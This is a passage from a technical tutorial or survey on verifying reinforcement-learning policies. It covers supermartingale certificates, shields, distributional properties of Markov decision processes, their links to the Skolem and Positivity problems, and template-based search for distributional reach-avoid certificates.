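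V is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below, so the probability that it ever reaches the unsafe level of 10 is at most 1/10. A higher probability would mean that its expected value had risen. V also cannot keep falling by ε on average forever without becoming negative, so with probability 1 either the run reaches the target or V reaches 10. The run therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9.

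This certificate can prove any bound below 10/11, but not 10/11 itself. For p = 10/11, V must be 11 at the hazard, which makes its expected next value from the start exactly 1, so V no longer falls in expectation. A bound of p = 1 is impossible when there are unsafe states, because V would have to be infinite there.

### Learning the policy and the certificate together

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks. They first train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe region. Then a learner and a verifier take turns:

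1. **Learn.** The learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of points. The output layer of V cannot produce negative numbers, so the first condition always holds.
2. **Verify.** The verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks a stricter version of the fourth condition at the grid points. It checks the second and third conditions on whole grid cells, using guaranteed bounds on the network's output.
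3. **Repeat.** If a check fails, the verifier adds the failing points to the learner's set and refines the grid.

The stricter check covers the points between the grid points. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes by one unit. L_f, L_π and L_V are such constants for the dynamics, the policy and V, and τ is the grid spacing. The verifier requires V to fall by more than τ × L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1) on average at each grid point. Moving to a nearby state reduces the average fall by at most this amount, so V still falls on average there. The learner also keeps the constants of both networks small, which allows a coarser grid.

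| Task | Verified probability | Verified by the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, two variables | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed |

The simpler method first finds a function that proves the system reaches the target, then calculates what this function implies about safety. The percentages are lower bounds, so the policies may do better. Each run had a three-hour limit. A grid with 1,000 points per variable has a million points for two variables and a trillion for four, so this kind of check quickly requires too much computation as the number of variables grows.

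In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with policies that had received only a fifth of the usual pre-training. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also change the policy, it verified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. They conclude that training on a reward designed for the task is not enough for a guarantee. The experiment supports this only for briefly trained policies, and a failed search does not show that a policy is unsafe.

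### Certificates for every omega-regular task

Reach-avoidance covers only part of what LTL can express. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificates for all omega-regular properties. The certificates use deterministic Streett automata, whose acceptance condition is the negation of the Rabin condition. For each pair of sets (A, B) in a Streett condition, a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often.

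The certificate has one non-negative function V for each pair. The expected value of V must fall by at least ε on states in A but not in B, may rise by a limited amount on states in B, and must not rise anywhere else. If a run kept visiting A after its last visit to B, V would have to fall without end, which is impossible for a non-negative function. The certificate also includes an invariant, which is a set of product states that the system never leaves. The conditions on V only have to hold in this set.

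In one of their examples, a number x starts at 100 and follows the rule x′ = 0.5x + w, where the noise w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The task is to settle permanently between −1 and 1 without ever falling below −1. The function V equals x + 1 until x enters this interval, and 0 afterwards. While x is at least 1, the expected next value of V is at most 0.5x + 1, so V falls by at least 0.5 on average. The invariant covers safety because the rule keeps x between −0.2 and 0.9 once it is there.

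Software can find such functions automatically. The user fixes a template such as V = ax + b for each automaton state, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy all the conditions. The solver can choose the controller's parameters at the same time. Abate and colleagues tested this on eleven problems with a single numerical variable, one of which also had an extra bit of memory. Each took between 0.09 and 29 seconds.

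These certificates only prove that a task succeeds with probability 1, so they cannot prove "always fast". They may also be hard to find even when they exist. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the requirement that V be non-negative, and reports that template-based searches then succeed substantially more often.

### From probability 1 to any probability

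Two papers from 2025 extend the method to other probabilities by splitting the claim in two. First, the system stays in some region I forever with probability at least p. Second, a run that stays in I satisfies the task with probability 1.

In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) prove the first part with a non-negative function V₀ that does not rise in expectation inside I and is at least 1 outside it. The probability of leaving I is then at most the value of V₀ at the initial state. For "always fast", I contains the start and the goal, and V₀ is 1/11 at the start, 0 at the goal and 1 at the hazard. The expected next value from the start is 0.45/11 + 0.05 = 1/11, so V₀ does not rise in expectation, and the system avoids the hazard with probability at least 10/11. Unlike the reach-avoid supermartingale, this certificate gives the exact probability, because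 it uses a separate function for progress towards the goal.

They prove that every finite system has an exact region I, and that for infinite systems some region comes as close to the true probability as desired. This applies to any requirement for which adding or removing a finite beginning of a run does not change whether the run satisfies it. Acceptance by an automaton is such a requirement once the automaton's state is part of the product.

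A solver may still miss a region that exists. In one test, a gambler starts with 10 coins, wins one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49 each round, and stops when he has none. The probability of going broke is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.670. The search proved a lower bound of 0.380 in 9 seconds with polynomials of degree 2, and 0.621 in 88 seconds with degree 5. The best V₀ is exponential in the number of coins, which low-degree polynomials approximate poorly.

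Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which are close relatives of the automata in LCRL. Here too, the controller makes the automaton's guesses, and the certificate has to show that the same choices serve both safety and progress. Their safety function begins at or below a negative number η and falls by at least ε on average while it is negative. Its change in one step always lies in an interval of length M. The probability that it stays below 0 forever is then at least

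1 − e^(8ηε/M²).

In their main example, a random walk starts between 2 and 3, moves by a random amount between −2 and 1, and gets stuck if it ever exceeds 100. It should keep returning to zero or below. The safety function is −9 + (5/16)x, with η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, so the bound is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.99995. This function reaches 0 at x = 28.8, so the certificate proves that the walk is very unlikely to get even that far. (As printed, the progress function is negative for some states with x above 9,494, which a strict checker would reject. No run reaches these states, and a smaller invariant would exclude them.)

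Henzinger and colleagues solved eleven tasks on such one-dimensional walks, all with a required probability of 0.9999. The solving time depended heavily on how the task was written. It ranged from 0.35 seconds for "eventually x ≤ 0" to 172 seconds for "eventually x ≤ 0, and eventually x ≤ 100", although the two tasks are equivalent because any x ≤ 0 also satisfies x ≤ 100.

Their certificates are incomplete, so a controller can satisfy a task without having one. For example, a fair random walk on the whole numbers reaches zero with probability 1 but takes infinitely long on average. A function that falls by ε at every step would imply a finite average time, so no such function exists for this walk.

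### What the checker must know

| Certificate | Required knowledge of the dynamics |
|---|---|
| Fixed-point certificate | All transition probabilities of a finite MDP |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | The dynamics function and its Lipschitz constant on a bounded state space, and the noise distribution |
| Streett supermartingale, 2024 and 2025 | A formula for the expected next value of V |
| Büchi supermartingale of Henzinger and colleagues | Piecewise polynomial dynamics, the range of the noise and its moments |

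The moments of the noise are its average, the average of its square, and so on, up to the degree of the polynomials. None of these methods works from samples alone. LCRL's probability estimate, by contrast, needs no model in advance, but it is exact only in the limit.

However, a certificate with some slack can remain valid even if the model is inexact. The function with values 1, 0 and 10 for "always fast" is valid for any hazard probability below 0.055, as long as the probability of returning to the start stays at 0.45. A user who can show that the true hazard probability is below this limit doesn't need to know it exactly.

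### Shielding

A shield is a program that sits between the agent and the environment and replaces any action that could break a safety rule. It works during learning and afterwards, whereas a certificate is a proof about a finished policy. In the three-state example, a shield for "never enter the hazard" would block "fast" at the start. Without the shield, an LCRL agent enters the hazard during training and learns from that to avoid it.

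The shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. A car moving too fast towards a wall has not crashed yet, but no action can save it, so the shield must keep it out of that state. This requires a model of the part of the environment that matters for safety. For an absolute ban, the model only needs to show which transitions are possible. In the example, it must include the fact that "fast" can lead to the hazard, but not the probability of 0.05. If the rule allows a small risk, the model needs probabilities too.

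According to Žikelić and colleagues, a common shield design uses a backup policy that takes over whenever the main policy might violate a constraint. They point out that some shields for noisy nonlinear systems give only statistical guarantees for each action, and that the errors accumulate over a run. If each action is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe with probability of about 0.37.

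A shield does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task. If the start also had a "wait" action, the shield would let the agent wait forever. A certificate can add this guarantee, as Abate and colleagues showed in 2024 with a heated room. The room's temperature must stay below 310 kelvin, and if the room is cold infinitely often, it must also be hot infinitely often. Finding a controller, an invariant and a certificate together took 28.6 seconds, including 23.7 seconds in the solver. With a shield that forces cooling at 305 kelvin and above, and an invariant supplied in advance, the total fell to 4.6 seconds and the solver time to 0.03 seconds.

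When the safety-relevant dynamics are unknown, the agent has to discover unsafe states itself. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, Ji and Filieri (2023) have the agent build a simplified model from its experience, with boxes around the unsafe states it has found. If the model's probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a chosen limit, a model checker extracts a small part of the model that is enough to exceed the limit. The agent then practises in a simulation of this part, where mistakes are harmless, before it returns to the real environment. The method reduced safety violations during exploration by 40.3% on average compared with standard Q-learning and deep Q-networks. It cannot prevent all violations, because the agent recognises an unsafe state only after entering it.

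## Properties of runs and properties of distributions

The certificates above bound the probability that a single run succeeds. The swarm requirement for the three-state example is that at least 90% of the swarm is on the goal at some step, and that no more than 10% is on the hazard at any step before then. Checking this requires following the whole distribution.

A distribution is a row vector μ with one probability per state. Under a memoryless policy, the Markov chain has a transition matrix P whose row s lists the probabilities of moving from s to each state. After one step, the probability of being in state t is the sum of μ(s)P(s, t) over all states s, so the new distribution is μP. The map from μ to μP is called the distribution transformer. Applying it repeatedly gives the stream μ, μP, μP², ….

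Under "always fast", with everything at the start, the stream begins as follows:

| Step | Start | Goal | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2025 | 0.775 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.899 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.954 | 0.005 |

The goal's share at step 2 is the 0.5 already there, plus half of the 0.45 still at the start, plus the 0.05 coming from the hazard. "Always fast" meets the swarm requirement at step 4, while "always slow" meets it only at step 11, when 1 − 0.8ⁿ first exceeds 0.9. For single runs, "always slow" was the better policy, with a probability of 1 against 10/11 for "always fast".

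Under "always fast", the mass on the goal approaches 1 rather than 10/11, because runs that pass through the hazard also reach the goal. The distribution gives the mass on each state but doesn't record the paths that led there.

A real swarm follows the stream only approximately. If 100 robots move independently, about five on average enter the hazard at the first step, but there is about a 1% chance that more than ten do.

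### Neither kind of property implies the other

Suppose that every state, including the hazard itself, leads to the hazard with probability 0.05 at each step, and that the system starts elsewhere. From the first step on, the hazard always holds exactly 5% of the probability mass, so the requirement "never more than 10% on the hazard" is always met. Yet a run enters the hazard within 50 steps with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92, and eventually with probability 1. A requirement on the distribution is appropriate if the hazard is a narrow passage that jams when too many robots are in it, but a requirement on runs is needed if every visit damages a robot.

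Conversely, every run can visit a state infinitely often without the distribution ever concentrating there. If two states A and B always lead to each other and half of the mass starts in each, every run alternates between them, so □◇A ∧ □◇B holds with probability 1. But the distribution is (0.5, 0.5) at every step, so A never holds 90% of the mass.

If each state led back to itself instead, the stream would be the same, but no run would visit both states. The stream therefore doesn't determine the probabilities of run-level properties.

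The alternating states also show why methods for runs don't carry over to distributions. The probability that a run satisfies a formula is an average over the starting states, weighted by the starting distribution. An algorithm can therefore compute one number per state and average them, as the fixed-point certificates do. Distributional requirements can't be checked by combining results for each state in this way. If all the mass starts in A, then A holds at least 90% of it immediately, and if all the mass starts in B, then A holds at least 90% one step later. But if half the mass starts in each state, A never holds 90%.

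### What PCTL* cannot express

Probabilistic model checkers often use the logic PCTL*, which adds nestable probability thresholds to LTL. The formula P≥0.9(○○○○goal) is true when the goal holds with probability at least 0.9 after four steps, so it constrains the fourth distribution in the stream. For any fixed deadline, a long enough PCTL* formula can therefore express the whole swarm requirement.

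Without a deadline, the formula would have to express that P≥0.9 holds after n steps for *some* n. P≥0.9(◇goal) doesn't express this, because runs can reach the goal at different times. In the alternating example, P≥0.9(◇A) is true, although at no step is 90% of the mass in A. Moving the threshold inside the "eventually" doesn't help, because it then applies to the future of a single run from the state it has reached.

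*MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) cites Beauquier and colleagues (2006) for the result that PCTL* cannot express such distributional properties. Researchers have therefore defined separate logics for them. Typical requirements are that the concentration of a certain complex in a chemical reaction network never exceeds 10%, or that one state is more probable than another at some future time.

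### When the two views agree

A state is absorbing if the system never leaves it after entering. The probability mass on that state therefore never decreases, and the mass at step n equals the probability that a run has reached the state by step n.

In the three-state example, the goal is absorbing but the hazard is not. Suppose the hazard kept everything that enters it. Under "always fast", the masses after n steps would be

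goal: (10/11)(1 − 0.45ⁿ), hazard: (1/11)(1 − 0.45ⁿ).

The mass at the goal now passes 90% at step 6 instead of step 4. The two masses approach 10/11 and 1/11, the probabilities that a run satisfies or violates ¬hazard U goal, respectively.

The product MDP has the same effect without any change to the environment, since the automaton never leaves "done" or "failed". The total mass on pairs whose automaton state is "done" is the probability of having succeeded so far. For a task that never ends, such as a patrol, "done" must mean that the run has entered an accepting end component and will follow a policy that satisfies the formula from there. Finding these components requires knowing which transitions are possible.

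The translation needs some care when a limit lies exactly on the threshold. Under "always slow", a run reaches the goal with probability 1, but the mass there is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is below 1 at every step. The run-level requirement "with probability at least 1" therefore holds, while "the goal holds all of the mass at some step" never comes true. With absorbing states, the possible cases are:

| Requirement on runs | Requirement on the stream | Relation |
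|---|---|---|
| reach the goal with probability > p | goal mass > p at some step | equivalent |
| reach the goal with probability ≥ p | goal mass ≥ p at some step | the stream requirement is stronger |
| enter the hazard with probability ≤ q | hazard mass ≤ q at every step | equivalent |
| enter the hazard with probability < q | hazard mass < q at every step | the run requirement is stronger |

In practice, the difference between properties of runs and properties of distributions is small. A proof that the probability of being in the goal set reaches 0.9999 at some step also proves that a run reaches the goal set with probability at least 0.9999.

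The probability mass in an absorbing state never falls, so only its limit matters, and a system of linear equations gives this limit in polynomial time. When mass can leave a state, the state's share may rise above the threshold and fall below it any number of times, so the limit is not enough.

### Four rooms and a question from number theory

In this example, robots move among four rooms, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring. At each step, a robot stays where it is with probability 0.4, moves to the next room with probability 0.45, to the opposite room with probability 0.1, and back one room with probability 0.05. All robots start in A. There are no decisions to make, so this is a Markov chain.

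The share of the robots in A is 1 at first, then 0.4, 0.215, 0.1915, 0.2237, 0.2488, 0.2559, and so on. From the first step onwards it equals

0.25 + ½ × 0.5ⁿ × cos(nθ),

where θ is the angle with cosine 0.6, about 53.13 degrees. The share approaches a quarter, but it keeps swinging from one side to the other, and the pattern never repeats because θ is not a rational fraction of a full turn.

A never holds exactly a quarter of the robots. Multiplying the difference from 0.25 by 2 × 10ⁿ gives a sequence of integers: 3, −7, −117, −527, −237, 11753, …. Each term is 6 times the previous one minus 25 times the one before that. A would hold exactly a quarter only if a term were zero, but every term leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The first two terms do, and each later term has the same remainder as the one before it, because 25 is divisible by 5 and 6 leaves a remainder of 1.

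In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous d terms, and the smallest possible d is the sequence's order. The Fibonacci numbers, for example, have order 2. For such a sequence of integers, the Skolem problem is to decide whether some term is zero, and the Positivity problem is to decide whether all terms are at least zero. A short argument was enough for the four rooms, but nobody knows a procedure that solves either problem for every sequence.

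For any finite Markov chain with rational probabilities, the probability mass at a state minus a rational threshold is a linear recurrence sequence, whose order is at most the number of states (after a few initial terms, if part of the chain dies out). Conversely, Akshay and others showed in 2015 that deciding whether the mass at some state ever equals a given number is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, and that deciding whether it always stays below a bound is at least as hard as the Positivity problem.

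A construction in the style of the four rooms shows why. For every linear recurrence sequence of whole numbers, there is a matrix M of whole numbers such that the sequence appears in one fixed entry of M, M², M³, …. If M has k rows, build a Markov chain with 2k states and the transition matrix

P = U + (ε/2) × [ M −M ; −M M ],

where every entry of U is 1/(2k), the semicolon separates the upper and lower blocks, and ε is small enough to keep all entries of P positive. In each row, M and −M cancel, so the row still sums to 1. In the powers of P, the cross terms between U and the second matrix cancel too. The probability of being in state j after n steps from state i, with both in the first block, is therefore

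1/(2k) + ½ εⁿ (Mⁿ)ᵢⱼ.

This equals 1/(2k) exactly when the n-th term of the sequence is zero, so a program that could answer every such question about Markov chains would also solve the Skolem problem. In the four-room example, M has the rows (3, −4) and (4, 3), and ε is 1/10.

*A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple argument that Positivity is at least as hard as Skolem. If uₙ is a linear recurrence sequence of integers, then so is uₙ² − 1. This new sequence is negative exactly where uₙ is zero, so deciding whether all its terms are at least zero also decides whether uₙ has a zero.

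### How much the hardness matters

For a single Markov chain, these difficulties arise only if the threshold is exactly a value that the mass approaches. Suppose we want to know whether room A ever holds less than 15% of the robots. At every step n ≥ 3, A's share is within 0.5ⁿ⁺¹ of its limit of 25%. This distance is at most 6.25 percentage points, so A holds at least 18.75% from step 3 on. Its shares at steps 0, 1 and 2 are 100%, 40% and 21.5%, so it never holds less than 15%. The same method works whenever the threshold differs from the limit. If the chain is periodic, like the two alternating states, the mass has a separate limit for each phase of the cycle, and the threshold must differ from all of them.

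But a natural requirement can have a threshold without a gap. For the four rooms, "no room ever gets less than its fair share" sets the threshold at exactly the limiting value.

Decidability also depends on the number of states. According to Bacik and colleagues, the Skolem problem is decidable up to order 4 and Positivity up to order 5. A program can therefore decide whether a mass ever equals a given number in any chain with up to four states, and whether it always stays within a bound in any chain with up to five.

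The problem becomes easier if the starting distribution is left open. Akshay and colleagues call this the uninitialised safety problem, which is to decide whether some policy can stay in a given set of safe distributions forever from at least one starting distribution. If the set is defined by linear inequalities with ≤ or ≥, this is decidable, even for MDPs. It is enough to look for a safe distribution that some memoryless policy leaves unchanged. If a stream of distributions stays in such a set forever, so do its running averages, because the set is convex. Over a long time, the average distribution hardly changes from one step to the next, so its limit points are safe distributions that some memoryless policy leaves unchanged.

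When the starting distribution is given, finding a safe unchanged distribution is not enough, because the system may have to pass through unsafe distributions to reach it. The hardness result applies even when the safe set only limits the probability mass of one state by a rational number. Under this result, no known procedure always gives an answer, but certificates may still prove safety in particular cases.

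### Is the Skolem problem still open?

The problem has been open for almost a century. Bacik and colleagues quote Terence Tao, who called this "faintly outrageous" because it means that nobody knows how to decide whether even very simple linear programs halt. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) gives an equivalent form of the problem, which asks whether a loop ever stops if it updates whole-number variables by linear rules and continues only while a linear condition holds.

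By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the zeros of a linear recurrence sequence consist of finitely many arithmetic progressions and a finite set of exceptions. The progressions can be computed, but no known proof that the set of exceptions is finite gives a bound on how far one must search to find them all.

Progress on the Skolem Problem has been slow. Results from the 1980s showed that it is decidable for sequences of rational numbers up to order 4, and *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) extended this to all algebraic numbers. Order 5 is still open. For sequences of any order, the problem is decidable if at most three roots of the characteristic polynomial share the largest absolute value, except that degenerate sequences first have to be split into simpler ones.

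Other results depend on conjectures. One is the Exponential Local-Global Principle, which is roughly the claim that a remainder argument like the one for the four rooms exists whenever a sequence has no zero. It applies to sequences that are infinite in both directions and whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots. If it holds, a program could search for a zero and for a suitable divisor at the same time, and one of the searches would succeed. Together with a second conjecture, the principle would settle the Skolem problem for ordinary sequences without repeated roots. Bacik and colleagues report that the problem is decidable for all sequences under assumptions about the gaps between prime numbers. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) notes that proving "large zeros" do not exist would be enough.

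The survey dates from July 2026, and AI systems have settled many famous problems since then. One of the new results is close to the Skolem problem. *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether some product of matrices from a given list is the zero matrix, even for 2-by-2 matrices. The work used OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, and the proof is formalised in Lean. The result does not settle the Skolem problem, because it allows products of different matrices in any order, while the Skolem problem is about the powers of a single matrix.

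The Skolem problem appears to be open still in early December 2026. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026), from November, describes it as open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of OpenAI's October results in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and logic, has no entry on the problem. This is weaker evidence, because the index does not cover the number theory in the same release, where a solution might have appeared.

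An algorithm for the Skolem problem would not necessarily decide distributional safety, which needs an algorithm for Positivity. Bacik and colleagues expect Positivity to be substantially harder. Deciding it at order 6 would yield new theorems on how well fractions can approximate certain numbers, and these theorems seem out of reach of current methods. Bacik and colleagues also give a sequence of order 10 for which they cannot tell whether all terms are at least zero.

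### Policies that need unlimited memory

An MDP also requires a choice of policy. For LTL tasks on a finite MDP, the policy only has to remember the automaton's state. Akshay and colleagues show that keeping the state distribution safe can require a policy with infinite memory and randomisation, even in very simple MDPs.

The MDP that they use as a running example has three states. From A, the agent can stay or move to B. B always leads to C, and C leads to A or back to itself with probability ½ each. Suppose that three quarters of the mass start in A and one quarter in B, and that B must hold exactly a quarter at every step. B empties completely each time, so a quarter of the total mass has to move from A to B at every step:

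| Step | Mass in A | Share of A that must move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 4/5 |

At step 0, everything in A has the same history, so a deterministic policy would move all of it or none, and the policy therefore has to randomise. If it treats everything in A alike, it also needs a new probability at every step, because the shares approach 1 without ever repeating.

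In this case, a policy with a little memory of each robot's route does not need the endless list of probabilities. It moves a third of the robots at step 0. Afterwards, each robot that has been in A from the beginning moves with probability ½ at every step, and each robot that arrives from C moves on at once. The total is a quarter every time.

A larger example defeats every finite memory. Put a quarter of the robots into room A of the ring and a quarter into a "decay" state, from which half of the robots leave for an exit at each step. Another quarter start at a gate, which also leads to the exit. The last quarter wait in a depot, where the policy decides at each step whether a robot waits or goes to the gate. The requirement is that the gate always holds exactly half of the sum "decay plus room A minus room C". This works out as

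⅛ × 0.5ⁿ × (1 + cos(nθ)),

with the same angle θ as before. The depot has enough robots, since only about 13.5% of the total ever have to leave it.

A policy with finite memory would turn the system into a finite Markov chain. The mass at the gate multiplied by 2ⁿ stays bounded here, so in such a chain it would eventually settle into a repeating pattern. But 1 + cos(nθ) never does. The policy must therefore keep an unbounded count of the steps, or something equivalent.

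A policy that depends only on the step count and the current state can produce any stream of state distributions that a history-dependent policy can. At step n, it takes each action in a state with probability equal to the fraction of that state's mass that takes the action under the history-dependent policy.

In both examples, the rule becomes simple again if the policy may use the current distribution. In the first example, the rule is "move from A to B with probability 0.25/μ(A)". This policy is distributionally memoryless, since it depends only on the current state and the current distribution. A robot can follow it without observing the rest of the swarm if it knows the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the number of steps so far, because it can then compute μ(A) itself.

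## Distributional reach-avoid certificates and how they are computed

The rule "move from A to B with probability 0.25/μ(A)" keeps a quarter of the mass in B forever, but a simulation can confirm this only up to the step where it stops. In 2023, Akshay and colleagues introduced a type of proof that covers the whole infinite sequence of distributions, and in 2024 they extended it to requirements with a target, such as the one for the robot swarm. Their algorithms search only for proofs of a simple form, because deciding whether any proof exists is at least as hard as the Skolem problem.

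### Invariants for safety

A distributional invariant is a set I of distributions that contains the whole stream. It is inductive if one step of the policy leads from every distribution in I to a distribution in I. To prove that a stream stays in a safe set H forever, it is enough to find an inductive invariant that contains the starting distribution and lies inside H. Conversely, if the stream is safe and the policy depends only on the current state and distribution, the set of all distributions in the stream is such an invariant.

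That set is usually infinite and has no short description, so Akshay and colleagues look for affine invariants, which are finite lists of inequalities. Each inequality compares a weighted sum of the masses on the states with a constant.

The MDP with states A, B and C shows why finding one takes some thought. Suppose all of A's mass always moves to B. As before, all of B's mass moves to C, and half of C's mass moves to A. Each state starts with a third of the mass, and C must always hold at least a quarter.

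The safe set itself is not inductive. A distribution with ¾ in A and ¼ in C is safe, but one step later C holds only ⅛. Adding the inequality μ(A) ≤ μ(C) excludes this distribution, and the two inequalities together are inductive:

- After one step, A holds ½μ(C) and C holds μ(B) + ½μ(C), so A still holds no more than C.
- Since μ(A) ≤ μ(C), A holds at most ½. The masses sum to 1, so the new mass in C equals ½ − ½μ(A) + ½μ(B), which is at least ¼.

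### Adding a target

Distributional reach-avoidance requires the stream to enter a target set T and to stay in the safe set H until then. What happens after the target does not matter, and repeated or longer-term requirements need other certificates. A distributional reach-avoid certificate is a pair (R, I), where I is again a set of distributions and the ranking function R gives each distribution a real number. It has to meet five conditions:

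1. I contains the starting distribution μ₀.
2. From every distribution in I that is not in T, one step of the policy leads to a distribution in I.
3. I lies inside H.
4. R is at least 0 everywhere in I.
5. From every distribution in I that is not in T, one step of the policy lowers R by at least 1.

Akshay and colleagues distinguish three versions of the problem. In the unit version, the starting distribution is given. In the existential version, the policy has to succeed from only one distribution in a set Init, and the algorithm can choose which one. The universal version requires success from every distribution in Init, which suits a user who knows the starting distribution only approximately. Its certificate must satisfy a stronger first condition, that I contains all of Init.

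The existential version also improves on the earlier decision procedure for uninitialised safety, which determines whether a safe starting distribution exists but does not return a policy. The certificate search returns both a safe starting distribution and a policy. If some policy leaves a safe distribution unchanged, the set containing only that distribution is an affine invariant.

### A certificate for "always fast"

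The following certificate proves that "always fast" meets the swarm requirement, whose thresholds are 90% on the goal and 10% on the hazard. Let s, g and h be the masses on the start, the goal and the hazard. One step of "fast" changes s to 0.45s, g to g + 0.5s + h, and h to 0.05s.

For the certificate, let I be the set of distributions with h ≤ 0.05, and let R = 20(1 − g). The five conditions hold for the following reasons:

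1. At the beginning, h is 0.
2. The new mass on the hazard is 0.05s, which is at most 0.05 because s is at most 1.
3. If the hazard holds at most 5%, it also holds at most 10%.
4. R is never negative because g is at most 1.
5. One step lowers R by 20(0.5s + h) = 10s + 20h. Before the target, g is below 0.9, so s + h is above 0.1. The fall is at least 10(s + h), which is more than 1.

Along the actual stream, R takes the values 20, 10, 4.5, 2.0 and 0.9. Until the swarm reaches the target, R must stay nonnegative and fall by at least 1 per step, so a starting value of 20 guarantees arrival within 20 steps. The swarm arrives at step 4. The bound is loose because the factor of 20 must also work for the slowest distribution in I, which has almost 90% of the mass on the goal and the rest at the start.

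The proof depends very little on the starting distribution. All five conditions still hold if we widen I to h ≤ 0.1, which makes the pair a universal certificate for every safe starting distribution. Simulation could not establish this because there are infinitely many starting distributions to test.

### Why the certificates are sound and complete

The certificates are sound because R cannot fall by 1 forever without becoming negative, so the stream must reach T. Until then, the first three conditions keep it inside I and therefore inside H.

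To prove completeness, suppose that a distributionally memoryless policy first reaches T at step N. Let I be the set {μ₀, …, μ_N}, and let R be the number of steps left to reach T. The ranks are well defined because no distribution can appear twice before the target. If one did, the policy would repeat the same steps forever. For "always fast", this certificate consists of five distributions with ranks 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

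A certificate adds little when both the policy and the starting distribution are given, because computing the stream with exact fractions until it enters T is already a proof. Invariants and ranking functions become useful when the starting distribution is uncertain, the algorithm still has to find the policy, or the requirement is to stay safe forever.

The completeness theorem has a small gap. Condition 3 applies to every distribution in I, including the one at which the stream enters T, but the requirement restricts only the distributions before it. Suppose the swarm must instead have 50% on the goal at some step and at most 4% on the hazard before then. "Always fast" achieves this at step 1, when the hazard holds 5%. No certificate exists, because I must contain this distribution under condition 2 but cannot under condition 3. Applying condition 3 only to distributions outside T closes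 the gap. The gap has no effect at the swarm's 90% and 10% thresholds, because every target distribution is then also safe.

Akshay and colleagues also prove that if any policy succeeds from μ₀, then a distributionally memoryless policy does too. If a policy succeeds from μ₀ in the fewest possible steps, its stream cannot visit the same distribution twice before the target, since cutting out the loop would give a faster policy. Each distribution therefore occurs at only one step, and the memoryless policy can assign to it the action probabilities used at that step.

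In the universal version, streams from different starting distributions may meet at the same distribution and then continue differently. The new policy follows the continuation that reaches the target soonest. The number of steps left falls at every step, so the stream still reaches the target.

### Searching with templates

The algorithm for memoryless policies searches for the policy and the certificate at the same time. It first writes down templates, which are formulas with unknown coefficients:

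- For each state and action, an unknown number gives the probability of taking that action.
- The ranking function is R = r₀ + r₁μ(s₁) + … + rₙμ(sₙ), with unknown r₀, …, rₙ.
- The invariant is a list of inequalities b₀ + b₁μ(s₁) + … + bₙμ(sₙ) ≥ 0, each with its own unknown coefficients. The user chooses how many inequalities there are, and this number is called the template size.

In the existential version, the starting distribution is unknown too. If the policy is given and only needs to be verified, the algorithm uses its known action probabilities. The sets Init, T and H must also be defined by affine inequalities.

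The algorithm then expresses the five conditions as constraints on the unknown coefficients. Most of these constraints have the form "for all distributions, if these inequalities hold, then that one holds". Solvers handle such constraints poorly because the same coefficients must work for infinitely many distributions.

Farkas' lemma removes the "for all" quantifier. If a system of affine inequalities has a solution, another affine inequality follows from the system exactly when it is a sum of nonnegative multiples of those inequalities plus a nonnegative constant. If the system includes equations, their multipliers may have either sign.

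Condition 5 for "always fast" shows how this works. The algorithm has to show that 10s + 20h − 1 ≥ 0 whenever the masses are non-negative, their sum is 1, and g is below 0.9. The following identity proves it:

10s + 20h − 1 = 10(0.9 − g) + 10h + 10(s + g + h − 1).

The first two terms on the right are non-negative and the third is zero. Anyone can check the identity by comparing coefficients, without considering individual distributions. The solver must also find the multipliers, which are all 10 here.

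The original lemma covers only inequalities with ≤ or ≥. Condition 5 assumes that the stream has not reached the target, which gives the strict inequality g < 0.9. Akshay and colleagues therefore use an extension of the lemma by Asadi and colleagues (2021). The safe set may also have a strict limit, such as "less than 10% on the hazard". An affine invariant is closed and bounded, so all its distributions stay below such a limit by some minimum margin, which the algorithm treats as another unknown. The 2023 method did not support strict limits.

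The resulting constraints are quadratic because they contain products of unknowns. For example, let p be the unknown probability of choosing "fast" at the start. After one step, a fraction 0.8 − 0.35p of the mass at the start is still there, so the new value of R contains the product of r₁ and p. Fixing the policy removes these products, but others remain because Farkas' lemma multiplies the unknown invariant by unknown multipliers. If the invariant were fixed as well, linear programming could find the ranking function.

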